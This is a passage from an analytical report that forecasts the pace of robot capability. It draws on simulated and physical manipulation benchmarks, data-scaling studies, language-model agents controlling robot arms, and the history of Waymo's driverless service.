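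Agents and trained policies don't receive the same information, however. Zhang and colleagues gave the language models a written description of each task and of the stages that earn credit, which the trained policies on the leaderboard did not have. The trained policies had learned from 100 demonstrations of most tasks, while the agents had learned from none. In mid-November the RoboDojo team published rules for its agent track and marked the entries that didn't follow them. Yang and colleagues explain that some prompts had included solution guides for particular tasks or the exact tolerances that the scoring program uses. Earlier scores on the agent track may not be comparable with one another.

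Agents also succeed at different tasks than trained policies do. GPT-6 Astra completed 31% of the Open tasks, against 2% for the best trained policy. It arranged number blocks to form the largest possible number in 60% of attempts, while every trained policy stayed below 5% on that task. But it completed only 4% of the Precision tasks and never inserted the tubes, which the best trained policy did in 59% of attempts. When building a tower, it could knock over the blocks already in place while reaching for the next one.

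Open tasks should hold trained policies back longest. Their median difficulty is 2782, about 700 points above the capability of WALL-OSS-1.0-lite. If agents continue to improve on tasks without demonstrations while trained policies handle the precise movements, a system that combines the two could saturate RoboDojo sooner than either would alone.

A newer test with a simulated humanoid shows a similar mix of strengths and gaps. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), each model practiced a task five times, kept its notes and code, and then attempted the task in ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts across ten tasks, and Fable 5.2 in 43. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every attempt at playing a melody on a toy piano and adding numbers on an abacus. But all the models together got only five dishes into a dishwasher rack in 90 attempts,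 and none ended an attempt with any laundry in the washing machine. The test is too new to show a trend, but a forecast of physical work has to include household jobs such as loading dishes and laundry.

### A second index, and a different break

Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) also reports an acceleration, using an index of the same general kind as Yang and colleagues'. The index, compiled by a company that evaluates robot policies, rates each policy by its odds of outscoring a rival on the same benchmark. The leading policy's odds of beating π0 doubled about every five months over two years, and have doubled about every five weeks since September 2026. This roughly fourfold speed-up is close to the one found when Diffusion Policy is the starting point.

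Two independent indices show a recent break, which is better evidence than one would be, but they differ on when it happened and what caused it. In Yang and colleagues' data, the break came in June or July, and seven of the eight record holders since then are policies trained for robots. In Playground's index, dedicated robot models are still on the slower two-year trend. The leader's odds of beating π0 stayed near 20 to 1 from GPT-6 Astra in September until Fable 5.2 in November, while Yang and colleagues' record rose by more than 100 points. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra then added 281 points within eight days, so the five-week doubling time depends heavily on those two releases.

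Playground suspects that AI companies have begun to train their general models for robot use. Across 21 language models, skill at controlling robots mostly tracked skill at coding, as expected, since these agents control robots by writing code. But GPT-6.2 Astra's robot-control rating is 382 points higher than its coding scores predict, and Fable 5.2's is 190 points higher, and general intelligence does not explain these gaps either.

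If that explanation is right, it could support either forecast. The large AI companies' attention could keep the pace high for years. But the first round of robot training may also bring a larger gain than any later round, since a model can go from no practice to some practice only once. Playground's results don't yet show which will happen. They do show that it is risky to project the pace of the whole field from agents alone, or the pace of agents from trained policies.

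### High scores and real skill

A policy can do very well on a benchmark without being very good at the skill the benchmark is supposed to measure. OpenVLA-OFT, a vision-language-action model from 2025, succeeds in 97% of LIBERO trials after training for that benchmark, but it almost never succeeds on RoboDojo. Its level is 657 points higher on LIBERO than on RoboDojo, which means its odds of success on LIBERO are more than 40 times better than a single capability rating would predict. A reader who knew only the LIBERO score in 2025 could easily have thought that learned manipulation was nearly solved.

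Changing the scene makes the same task much harder. The four benchmarks include 69 tasks with both a standard and a randomized version, and the randomized version was always harder. On RoboTwin, randomization made tasks a median of 424 points harder, enough to cut an expected score from 50% to 8%. Yang and colleagues also cite LIBERO-Plus, a version of LIBERO with altered conditions, as evidence that near-perfect scores can be fragile.

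Small technical settings can also affect scores. A newer version of the physics software changed the starting scene of one LIBERO task, and π0's successes rose from 11 to 37 out of 50. For NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5, Yang and colleagues measured 54% on one set of SimplerEnv tasks, another group measured 62%, and NVIDIA itself reported 68%. The gap between 54% and 68% is about 100 points on the Elo scale, more than the record rose in a typical year before June 2026.

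Errors of this kind make individual ratings unreliable, but they bias the trend only if they have grown or shrunk over time. Some evidence suggests they have not. When Yang and colleagues added results from an audit by Jiang and others, who reran SimplerEnv under shifted conditions, the ratings moved by a median of only 3 points. The sharp rise in RoboTwin scores in the autumn of 2026 also came on its randomized tasks, where memorizing a familiar scene helps least. If recent policies were merely better tuned to fixed layouts, we would expect most of the improvement on the clean tasks.

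Simulators also remove some of the difficulties of controlling a real robot. When Anthropic tested language models as direct controllers, it paused the simulation between calls to the model, because otherwise the models would have reacted too slowly to control anything. Anthropic did this deliberately to measure the best case, but a real robot's surroundings keep changing while the model computes. Scores on such a test can rise quickly without the robot becoming fast enough for a job.

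It is harder to tell whether the simulated pace of progress carries over to physical robots than whether the simulated ranking does. NVIDIA reports that the ranking on its simulated benchmark RoboLab correlates strongly with the ranking on RoboArena, which tests policies on real robots. But policies can keep the same order while the gaps between them shrink. If a new policy lost 300 points on moving to a real robot and an old one lost 100, the new policy's lead of 500 points would fall to 300, and the measured pace would fall by 40%. RoboDojo has 18 physical tasks as well as its simulated ones, but Chen and colleagues did not design them as matching pairs, so the difference between a policy's two scores doesn't measure how much it loses on a real robot.

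## Experiments on physical robots: what drives the gains and what limits them

A policy's lead in simulation can disappear on a real robot. The fast trend in simulated tests starts with the release of G0.5 in June 2026. G0.5 succeeds on RoboDojo about twice as often as π0.5, which Physical Intelligence released in 2025. In *RoboColosseum*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained both policies on the same 100 demonstrations per task and ran them on physical robots. With a Franka arm, a standard research model, π0.5 succeeded in 84% of attempts and G0.5 in 16%. With the much cheaper SO-101 arm, the rates were 78% and 40%.

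This comparison covers only five tasks per arm, with 25 attempts at each. The five policies also ranked quite differently from one robot to another (agreement was 0.24, where 1 means identical rankings), so G0.5 may suit these arms badly. But if other recent leaders' results drop as much on physical robots, then physical robots have improved much more slowly than Yang and colleagues' simulated trend suggests. No record of physical tests seems to cover enough policies and years to measure this directly.

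Another way to judge whether fast progress will last is to find its cause. A new training method may raise performance once, while a growing resource, such as data, can keep raising it as long as the resource grows.

### What pretraining adds

The cleanest test of pretraining is the Toyota Research Institute's *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Barreiros, Beaulieu et al., 2025). It compares policies of the same design, some of which learned only from demonstrations of a single task, while others first learned from about 1,700 hours of data on hundreds of tasks and then from the same demonstrations.

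The people who scored the physical trials didn't know which policy was running. They ran the policies in random order and used a picture of the intended starting scene to put the objects in the same places each time. Each policy attempted each physical task 50 times.

Pretraining helped most when conditions changed. Across 16 simulated tasks in the pretraining data, the pretrained policies significantly outperformed the single-task ones on three tasks under normal conditions and on ten under altered conditions. Pretrained policies also needed fewer demonstrations to learn new tasks. When setting a breakfast table, the single-task policy failed in all 50 attempts, and a pretrained policy made more progress with 15% of the demonstrations than the single-task policy did with all of them. Barreiros and colleagues estimate that pretraining cuts the task-specific data needed by a factor of three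 to five.

That is a large saving, but switching to pretraining provides it only once. Later gains have to come from more or better pretraining. Performance improved smoothly as the researchers added pretraining data. The study therefore doesn't support the idea that robots suddenly improve once their training data passes some threshold, although 1,700 hours is small by today's standards.

Without the extra training on each task, the pretrained policies were not consistently better than single-task ones. Barreiros and colleagues also warn that many robotics papers may be measuring noise. After 50 trials, the 95% confidence interval for a success rate is usually 20 to 30 percentage points wide, and many robotics experiments use fewer trials.

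### How much more data helps

Teleoperation is a slow way to collect data because every hour of it occupies a robot. Handheld grippers with cameras let people record tasks without a robot. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), from the phone maker Xiaomi, reports more than 100,000 hours of recordings gathered with such devices in homes, shops, offices and factories.

To measure the effect of data, they pretrained the same model on different shares of about 20,000 of those hours. Every version then received identical further training on robot data. The robots attempted four jobs, including storing shoes and tidying a sofa, in rooms and with objects that were not in the training data. The odds in this table follow from the success rates:

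| Hours of pretraining recordings | Success on real robots | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 0.35 |
| 2,500 | 53% | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 69% | 2.2 |
| 20,000 | 75% | 3.0 |

The first 2,500 hours of data added 27 percentage points to the success rate, while the last 10,000 added only six. But the odds of success rose by a fairly steady 35 to 40% with each doubling from 2,500 hours onward. If they kept rising at that rate, reaching 99% success would take about 34 million hours, roughly 1,700 times as much data as the largest version used. This estimate is very rough, because distinguishing a six-point gain from chance would take many hundreds of trials. Increasing the model's size from 2.6 billion to 10.5 billion parameters also raised the success rate from 61% to 79%.

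Training on the particular job is a much cheaper route to 99%. The American start-up Generalist combines it with even more pretraining data. In November 2025, Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* introduced a policy pretrained on 270,000 hours of recordings and gave a formula for the effect of data:

L(D) = (D_c/D)^α

Here L is the policy's error when it predicts the next movement in a recording, D is the amount of pretraining data, and D_c and α are constants fitted to each kind of task. Each doubling of D divides L by 2^α. This helps a company decide how much data to buy, but L doesn't measure how often the robot fails, because a tiny error at the wrong moment can make it drop a phone, while a larger one in mid-air may do no harm.

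Five months later, Generalist announced GEN-1, which needed only about an hour of robot data for each task. These are its success rates on three tasks, compared with those of GEN-0 and a version without pretraining:

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

GEN-0's average success rate of 64% corresponds to odds of less than 2 to 1, and GEN-1's 99% to odds of 99 to 1. More data can't explain much of this gain. The dataset nearly doubled, to just over 500,000 hours, which at the rate in Xiaomi's test would raise the odds by only about a third. Generalist also credits more computing power, practice by trial and error, human guidance and changes in how the model runs. If these account for most of the gain, data curves understate how fast robots can improve.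 But gains from these sources are also harder to predict, because new training methods don't arrive at a steady rate.

GEN-1 is also faster. It folds a box in 12 seconds, while π0 and GEN-0 both took about 34. Speed on this task therefore did not improve between October 2024 and November 2025, then almost tripled in five months. However, Generalist chose the tasks and acknowledges that others it tried did not reach 99%. In August 2026 it announced GEN-1.5, which can learn simple, short tasks from a single example without retraining.

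### Gains from general AI models

Language-model agents improve because AI companies train better general models, even if no one collects more robot data. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) measured how fast this is happening on a physical robot. The title refers to computer scientist Rich Sutton's observation that general methods backed by more computing power tend to overtake specialized ones.

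Nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google controlled a robot with two arms. The six tasks, taken from RoboDojo, included stacking bowls, capping a pen and putting objects in a safe. As in Zhang and colleagues' simulated tests, the models chose target positions for the grippers from camera images. Each model had 20 attempts at each task, with up to 40 actions per attempt. Models earned credit for partial progress, such as 25% for each of three objects placed in the safe and 25% for closing the lid.

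The best average score doubled every 53.9 days between July and October 2026, with a 95% interval of 36 to 60 days. The top score was 48.4%, from Google's Gemini 4 Argon. At this rate, the score would pass the maximum of 100% about eight weeks after Argon's release, so the doubling time can't be projected beyond those four months.

The scores also came mostly from partial progress. The exception was bowl stacking, which the five stronger models completed in at least 70% of attempts. The hardest task was standing two bottles upright, partly because the bottles were near the limit of the arms' reach. In 180 attempts, the models stood up one bottle six times and never stood up both.

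GPT-6 Astra graded every attempt from video, including its own. Any grading mistakes would affect the whole trend, and a bias toward its own attempts would raise its score. The 40-action limit may matter more. Leet and colleagues found that the models rarely got stuck and could usually identify the next step, so low scores often came from running out of actions. The weaker models wasted many of their actions. GPT-5.6 Sol closed its gripper on nothing in 64% of its grasps, compared with 32 to 39% for several stronger models.

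Jia, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation*, allowed up to two hours per attempt and got much better results with the same make of arm. Their agent could write and run its own programs during the task, and it had a camera that measures depth. With GPT-6 Astra in control, it succeeded at least 80% of the time in seven of eight set-ups. They then made a faster version that groups several movements into one request and reuses measurements of the scene. Times and costs here are averages over successful attempts:

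| Task | Success | Time and cost | Success, faster version | Time and cost, faster version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembling four pairs of parts | 8 of 10 | 37 min, $17 | 5 of 5 | 8 min, $4 |
| Building a block pyramid | 10 of 10 | 22 min, $12 | 5 of 5 | 10 min, $4 |
| Turning six dice to a given number | 10 of 10 | 38 min, $21 | 5 of 5 | 17 min, $8 |
| Throwing an object at a target | 9 of 10 | 11 min, $8 | 4 of 5 | 4 min, $2 |
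| Folding a towel | 5 of 5 | 51 min, $24 | Not tested | Not tested |

The Berkeley robot of 2010 folded a towel in 20 minutes. This agent, 16 years newer, took two and a half times as long. Unlike the Berkeley robot, it worked from a video of the task and had no program written for towels. Much of the delay came from the language model. In one 48-minute assembly, planning and reasoning took 68% of the time and the robot's movements took 24%.

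Jia and colleagues also compared models on a shorter assembly task. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, two of the weaker models in Leet and colleagues' test, each succeeded in all five attempts, as did GPT-6 Astra. The models differed mainly in speed. GPT-5.6 Sol, from July, took 14 minutes on average, and GPT-6 Astra, from September, took about nine. This is a small sample from one task, but it suggests that the 54-day doubling time is due less to models becoming able to do new things than to their getting more done in 40 actions.

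Speed still matters for practical use, and Leet and colleagues found that it improved rapidly too. The best rate rose from 12 completed stages an hour to 54 in 57 days, and the lowest cost fell from $2.36 per stage to $0.38. But no single model achieved both. GPT-6 Astra set the speed record on OpenAI's ultrafast service, at $4.51 per stage, while Gemini 3.8 Flash, the cheapest model, took about four minutes per stage. Argon, which had the highest score, completed only seven stages an hour, fewer than the fastest model did in July.

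Robots also need to move safely. Zhang and colleagues halted their tests of GPT-6 Astra on real arms after it repeatedly moved them unsafely and damaged the equipment, though nobody was hurt. Leet and colleagues reduced this risk by adding software that limits how far an arm can move in one action. Results also vary a lot by task. In *Transferring the Intelligence of VLMs to Robotic Control* (2026), a robot directed by a vision-language model put a block in a basket in nine of ten attempts and stacked blocks in five, but never managed to fold a cloth.

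Nguyen and colleagues ran a much broader test, with 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, offices, parks, food courts and factories. They tested five vision-language-action models and three language-model agents. At each site, an evaluator made up a task using the objects at hand. Two of the systems then attempted it in turn, without training on it, and the evaluator didn't know which was which.

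No system succeeded more than 13% of the time in any category of task. The success rate was 31% on tasks the evaluators rated easy and 0.4% on the hardest. In the 901 comparisons between an agent and a trained policy, the agent made more progress 394 times and the policy 265 times, with the rest tied. General models have therefore caught up with specialized ones at unfamiliar tasks, but both succeed far too rarely for paid work.

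With 100 demonstrations per task, recorded at the test site, the best policies reached 82 to 94% on the three kinds of arm. The tasks differed, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that a business can already get a useful robot for a fixed job if it collects demonstrations where the robot will work. Replacing people who do many different jobs would require far more demonstrations or much better transfer.

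### Goldberg's data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, believes the shortage of robot data will hold the field back for a long time. In a 2025 article in *Science Robotics*, he estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model. That is almost 900 million hours, around 1,750 times as many as in GEN-1's training data.

Generalist's GEN-0 announcement had a section headed "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data" and reported that the company was adding more than 10,000 hours of data a week. At that rate, it would take about 1,700 years to close Goldberg's gap. If the dataset instead kept growing at the same percentage rate as it did between November 2025 and April 2026, the gap would close in about five years. The two figures Generalist has published aren't enough to determine which projection is more realistic, because adding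 a constant 10,000 hours a week would also produce close to the reported growth from 270,000 hours to just over 500,000 in five months.

A better reply is that robots may need far less data. An hour of reading isn't equivalent to an hour of folding laundry, and nobody has shown that a robot needs as many hours of experience as a language model needs of text. In Toyota's experiments, pretraining helped with only 1,700 hours of data. Language-model agents already have partial success without any robot data collected for the purpose, because they use what they have learned from text and images. However, they tend to fail at precise movement, and text contains little information about that.

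Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering to make robots good enough to sell, then letting them collect data as they work. Warehouse robots and driverless cars already do this. If most robot data had to come this way, progress in capability would depend on deployment, which has grown much more slowly. That would probably favor the long-window forecast at first. Later, if better robots sold faster and brought in more data, progress could speed up.

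### Touch, hands and batteries

Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot vacuum maker iRobot, thinks developers are collecting the wrong kind of data. In his 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argues that video leaves out touch, on which human dexterity depends. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors. In an experiment he describes, a person took about seven seconds to pick up a match and light it, but roughly four times as long after an anesthetic numbed the fingertips. He adds that machine learning succeeded with speech and images partly because engineers already had good ways to record and represent them, and that engineers have no such tradition for touch.

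Some of the failures in Leet and colleagues' experiments are what Brooks would expect. The bowls' walls were so thin that the gripper gave the same reading whether it was holding a bowl or had closed on nothing. As a result, weaker models often let go of a bowl they were holding and tried again. In another trial, Opus 5.5 squeezed a pen lid on its curved side and shot it out of reach, whereas a person would have felt the lid begin to slip.

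But the stronger models got around the problem with the bowls by lifting the gripper and checking visually whether the bowl came with it. Xiaomi's policy, which receives camera images and the robot's own position but no touch signals, also improved most on tasks with a lot of contact. Its success rate at tidying shoes rose from zero without pretraining on movement to 75% with 20,000 hours of it. Even the person with numb fingers eventually lit the match. A lack of touch may therefore make robots slow and clumsy at many jobs without preventing them from doing those jobs.

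The lack of touch sensing is a more serious obstacle where a robot can't check its work by looking, or where the first mistake breaks something. A mechanic can feel that a bolt has gone in at an angle before any damage is visible. If jobs like this need touch, much of the data collected so far will be of little use for them, and developers will have to gather new data with better sensors. They have begun to add such sensors. Amazon's Vulcan, for example, can measure the force of its contact with the goods it handles.

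A related limit is that robot hands are much harder to control than the simple two-fingered grippers on most of the robots in these experiments. A gripper needs only one number to set how far it opens. When Zhang and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra play a piano with two robotic hands, the controller had to output 45 numbers 20 times a second. Astra wrote a program to do this instead of choosing each movement itself. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), the robotics company Galbot reports that Astra struggled to coordinate finger contacts when it controlled a hand directly. With help from a trained policy, it succeeded in five of ten dexterous trials.

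More complex bodies are difficult to control even without humanlike hands. Nguyen and colleagues' humanoid, a Unitree G1, had the same kind of two-fingered grippers as many robot arms, but some of its tasks combined handling objects with walking. After 100 demonstrations of each task, none of the five policies completed any task. The best met 23% of the criteria for partial progress.

Batteries are a smaller problem, because for most indoor work short battery life adds to the cost of a robot without preventing its use. The G1 runs for about two hours on a charge, far short of a working shift. The energy that batteries store per kilogram has improved by only a few percent a year, and pretrained policies don't speed that up. But robots can change batteries, as UBTech's Walker S2 humanoid does by itself in about three minutes, and a fixed arm can run from a wall socket.

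### If investment stops rising

As with laundry folding, some of the recent gains came from spending that may not keep growing. Generalist, for example, collects its data through a worldwide network of wearable devices and robots, according to the investment research firm Sacra.

Progress could slow even if investment stayed constant. In both Xiaomi's and Generalist's results, performance depends on how many times the data doubles. Starting from 500,000 hours, a company that collects 10,000 hours a week needs about a year for the first doubling, two for the second and four for the third. Anyone who projects steady improvement from data is therefore also assuming that collection will keep speeding up, either because budgets grow or because each hour gets cheaper.

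Collection has become cheaper, which is the best reply to this worry. Generalist pretrained GEN-1 without any robot data, using recordings from low-cost devices that people wore while they worked. Xiaomi used a vision-language model to describe what happens in its 100,000 hours of recordings. This took about two weeks and would have been prohibitively expensive by hand. But such savings are limited, since somebody still has to perform the tasks.

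A fall in robotics investment would affect trained policies more than language-model agents. AI companies develop general models for other customers, so the agents would probably keep improving even if robotics start-ups ran out of money. A wider fall in AI investment would slow both.

### Can automated research speed up physical work?

AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, which could make robots improve faster than either past rate implies. The usual objection is that an experiment with a real robot takes as long as it takes. Suppose that physical trials account for a share p of the time a robotics project needs, and that automation makes the rest of the work k times faster. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

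1/(p + (1 − p)/k)

If trials take 30% of the time and everything else becomes ten times faster, the project speeds up by a factor of 2.7. Even if the other work took no time at all, the factor could not exceed 3.3. If trials take 10% of the time, these figures rise to 5.3 and 10. The true share surely varies from project to project, and there doesn't seem to be a good estimate.

Physical trials take a lot of labor. Nguyen and colleagues hired up to 30 full-time operators, and their main test took about 11,400 attempts over 41 days. Barreiros and colleagues ran more than 25 times as many trials in simulation as on real robots.

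Simulation can avoid the delay, but it can also mislead an automated researcher. Jia and colleagues tested ASPIRE, a system in which an AI model writes a robot program, tries it out and corrects it. ASPIRE's program for building a block pyramid succeeded in all 25 simulated trials. After the system refined it on the real robot, the program succeeded in one of ten attempts. In assembling four pairs of parts, ASPIRE succeeded in 20 of 25 trials in simulation and none of ten on the real robot.

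Automation can still make physical trials more productive. Nguyen and colleagues found that when software chose the most informative pairs of policies to compare, 400 to 500 trials ranked the policies about as reliably as 1,000 trials of randomly chosen pairs. AI models can also grade the attempts, as GPT-6 Astra did for Leet and colleagues, though people need to check the grades. A laboratory with 100 robots can run 100 trials at once. The delay then depends mainly on money and equipment, and the rapid growth of robot production should make the equipment cheaper.

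If automation speeds up AI research, language-model agents should get better at controlling robots before trained policies do. A new general model can control an existing arm as soon as it comes out, and most of the work of developing it needs no robot. These agents would still need physical tests before working near people, since GPT-6 Astra topped the simulated leaderboard and then damaged the real equipment.

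## Robots in service: driverless cars, warehouses and homes

Developers have to test a robot around people before it can work near them, and driverless cars show how long this testing can take. Driverless cars also have the longest record of any autonomous robot that has gone from demonstration to paid service.

### From the DARPA races to paid rides

In March 2004 DARPA offered $1 million to the team whose driverless vehicle finished first on a course of about 142 miles through the Mojave Desert. No vehicle finished, and the best entry, from Carnegie Mellon University, covered a little over seven miles. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a similar 132-mile course, and Stanford's won in just under seven hours. The 2007 contest took place in a mock city on a disused air base, where the vehicles had to merge, park and obey traffic law among other cars. Six of the eleven finalists completed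 the course, and Carnegie Mellon won.

Google hired several leading engineers from these contests and in 2009 started the project that became Waymo. In 2015 a blind man, Steve Mahan, rode alone in one of its cars on public streets in Austin, Texas. In 2017 Waymo began regular tests in a suburb of Phoenix with nobody in the driver's seat, and in October 2020 it opened driverless rides to the general public there. It therefore took 13 years to get from the mock city to a service that anyone in the area could use, including five years after the first ride without a driver.

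Waymo gave 15 million rides in 2025 and was operating in 15 American cities by late October 2026, Hong (2026) reports in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*. That month Sundar Pichai, chief executive of its parent company Alphabet, said Waymo's cars had driven more than 300 million miles autonomously, according to 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026).

Waymo estimates that over the 270 million miles its cars drove through June 2026, they had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with serious injuries. It estimates the difference at 841 injury crashes, which implies that its cars had about one injury crash every 1.5 million miles, while human drivers would have had about one every 260,000 miles.

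Waymo makes these estimates itself, although Quartz (2026) notes that the research has been peer-reviewed. Quartz also reports the objection that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. Waymo compares its cars with human crash rates on surface streets, so the figures are weak evidence about freeways, where its cars had serious trouble in 2026.

### What the delay was made of

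Much of the delay came from rare situations. In his debate with Cotra, the journalist Timothy B. Lee recalls that Waymo's software handled 99% of cases correctly ten years earlier. The date it would reach 99.99% turned out to be very hard to predict, though people had thought they could extrapolate it.

Waymo is still discovering rare situations that its cars handle badly. It opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 and stopped them in May 2026, after its cars drove into construction zones (Popa, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*, 2026). *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reports that this had happened more than a dozen times since early April. The fleet was driving nearly 4 million miles a week at the time, so there was roughly one incident for every two million miles on roads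 of all kinds. Few test programs would be large enough to catch a fault that rare.

The recall notice, quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*, gives two causes. The cars sometimes failed to recognize the construction zone, and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo changed the software and resumed freeway rides in late July. On 5 November three of its cars drove into another closure, and a day later one tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. California then banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and the company paused freeway rides everywhere.

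Testing takes a long time when the important failures are rare. If human drivers have r fatal crashes per mile, the chance that an equally dangerous fleet drives N miles without one is about e^(−rN), which falls below 5% once N exceeds 3/r. With r at roughly 1.2 per 100 million miles, the fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that it was safer than people. Waymo reported on its first million miles without a driver in February 2023 (Waymo, 2023). Its total was 220 million at the end of March 2026 (Waymo, 2026), so it passed 250 million that spring.

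Regulation and reliability are hard to separate because regulators respond to failures. California approved a large expansion of Waymo's service area in August 2026, three months before the freeway ban. The state will lift the ban once Waymo shows that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles.

The service also needs a lot of capital. Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026 and borrowed another $5 billion in October. Hong reports that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million. Some of that loss comes from the division's other businesses, but driverless taxis are still expensive to expand six years after they opened to the public.

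### How fast driving improved, and how fast it spread

The best estimate of the rate of improvement is for Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which a person has to supervise. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), by the AI evaluation group METR, uses crowdsourced data on how far the system drives between disengagements, when the person takes over. METR gave city and highway miles equal weight and converted distances into driving time. The driving time that the system had an even chance of completing without a disengagement doubled about every 20 months. For software, mathematics and science questions, METR found doubling times of two to six months.

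Owners may switch the system on mainly where they expect it to work, which could bias the estimate. METR thinks Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla but couldn't find usable data on Waymo. Still, the estimate is a rare measurement of a robot improving in daily use. When failures are rare, doubling the distance between them roughly doubles the odds of completing a given trip. At 20 months per doubling, raising the chance of completing a trip from 99% to 99.99% would take 11 years, which makes the long wait for driverless taxis less surprising.

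eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that Waymo's weekly rides grew from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025. The forecasting service FutureSearch dates the company's announcement of 500,000 weekly rides to late March 2026, and Waymo has not announced a higher round number since. Using the state regulator's data, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) puts rides in California alone at about 357,000 a week in September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier.

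| Period | Weekly rides | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 to April 2025 | 10,000 to 250,000 | 5 months |
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 250,000 to 500,000 | 11 months |
| September 2025 to September 2026, California only | About 238,000 to 357,000 | 20 months |

The number of rides rose sharply after 2022 but has grown more slowly since. California is Waymo's most developed market, and newer cities are probably growing faster. The freeway pause also reduced rides in July and August. FutureSearch reports that the whole fleet's weekly mileage rose by about half between the second quarter of 2026 and late November, but mileage overstates demand because it includes miles driven without a passenger. In California, those made up 48% of miles in the third quarter, up from 41% in the second.

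Extrapolating from either the long record or recent growth would have predicted driverless rides poorly. A projection made in 2022 from the number of rides since 2007 would have missed almost all of the coming rise. eWeek noted that if growth continued at its 2023 to 2025 rate, Waymo would probably reach a million rides a week by early 2026, but in February 2026 it was giving a little over 400,000.

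The sudden rise in rides could also have come from steady improvement in the cars. A company can sell almost no driverless rides until its cars are safe enough to go without a driver. After that, rides can grow as fast as the company can add cars and cities. Robots that have to work unsupervised in homes could follow the same pattern, so their absence from homes today is weak evidence of how quickly they will spread later.

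### What autonomous robots could do in early 2026

For its survey, Epoch AI looked for the best robot at each of 14 tasks, whatever its shape, and assigned each task to one of five stages:

| Stage | What it means | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Production deployment | Robots do it commercially, with proven economic value | Picking varied warehouse goods; underwater inspection |
| Pilot deployment | Robots do it for real, in limited areas or conditions | Carrying a person through a large building; delivering food |
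| Validated in lab | Robots do most of it fairly reliably in controlled settings | Sorting packages; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Significant limits in lab | Robots have some of the skills, with severe constraints | Cabling a PC; inserting keys and other small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
| Early research | Robots have done only fragments of it | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |

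Half of the tasks are in the two lowest stages, often because robots can do parts of a chore but not all of it. Figure's humanoid can load a dishwasher, add detergent and start it, but it hasn't handled small cutlery. Robots from Physical Intelligence can clean a greasy pan and wipe a counter, but no robot has cleaned a whole kitchen. A wheeled robot from Loki Robotics has taken trash out of a building by elevator, but it has only one arm and can't close the bag.

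Even when robots are in commercial use, people do some of the work. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers, apparently faster than a person, but an employee has to bring the robot to the right place. Lee expects this arrangement to last, because a simple robot that does most of a job is usually cheaper and easier to repair than a humanoid that does all of it.

Epoch AI found that robots typically take 3 to 10 times as long as people to do a task, but it doesn't consider speed the main obstacle because a robot can work 20 hours a day. This is a good argument for homes but a weaker one for businesses. A robot working 20 hours a day matches a person's eight-hour shift only if it takes no more than 2.5 times as long per task. If it takes 10 times as long, it does only two hours of human work a day.

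Transfer to unfamiliar settings is the more serious problem. Only for laundry and tidying, out of the six household tasks, was there good evidence that robots could handle unfamiliar homes and objects. Physical Intelligence had trained its tidying policy on data from around 104 homes. In new homes, the policy performed almost as well as one trained in those new homes, but it often failed on the first try. Nobody had tested how well a robot that had practiced on a nearly empty dishwasher coped with a nearly full one.

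### Deployments since then

Epoch AI's rating for laundry should probably go up. At the time of its assessment, Dyna's robots had folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, but no company had deployed robots for mixed clothing. Sunday's trial in 20 homes in the fall of 2026 therefore moves basic laundry from the laboratory to pilot deployment.

It is less clear whether package sorting deserves a higher rating. Figure's humanoids have come close to human speed since the demonstration that Epoch AI rated, but they did so in the company's own livestream, which isn't evidence of paid work for a customer. No documented deployment seems to justify a higher rating for kitchen cleaning, cooking or furniture assembly. Only one of the 14 tasks therefore clearly deserves a higher rating, in a year when the best score in simulation rose by 257 Elo points in four months.

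In factories, humanoids have mostly done narrow jobs. The Chinese battery maker CATL uses them to plug connectors into battery packs. This is hard because the attached cables twist and sag, but CATL claims 99% reliability at human speed. Figure's humanoids spent much of 2025 loading sheet-metal parts into a welding fixture at a BMW plant in South Carolina, and the company says they loaded more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours. In both cases the robot repeated one job at a workstation prepared for it. Even in these conditions, a robot making 100 connections an hour with 99% reliability would leave about one failed connection an hour for someone to find and fix.

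Home robots rely more openly on remote operators. 1X sells its Neo humanoid for $20,000, or $500 a month, and has told buyers that its staff can operate the robot remotely for chores it hasn't learned. Laundry done this way is evidence about demand and may produce useful training data, but it doesn't show that Neo can do laundry on its own.

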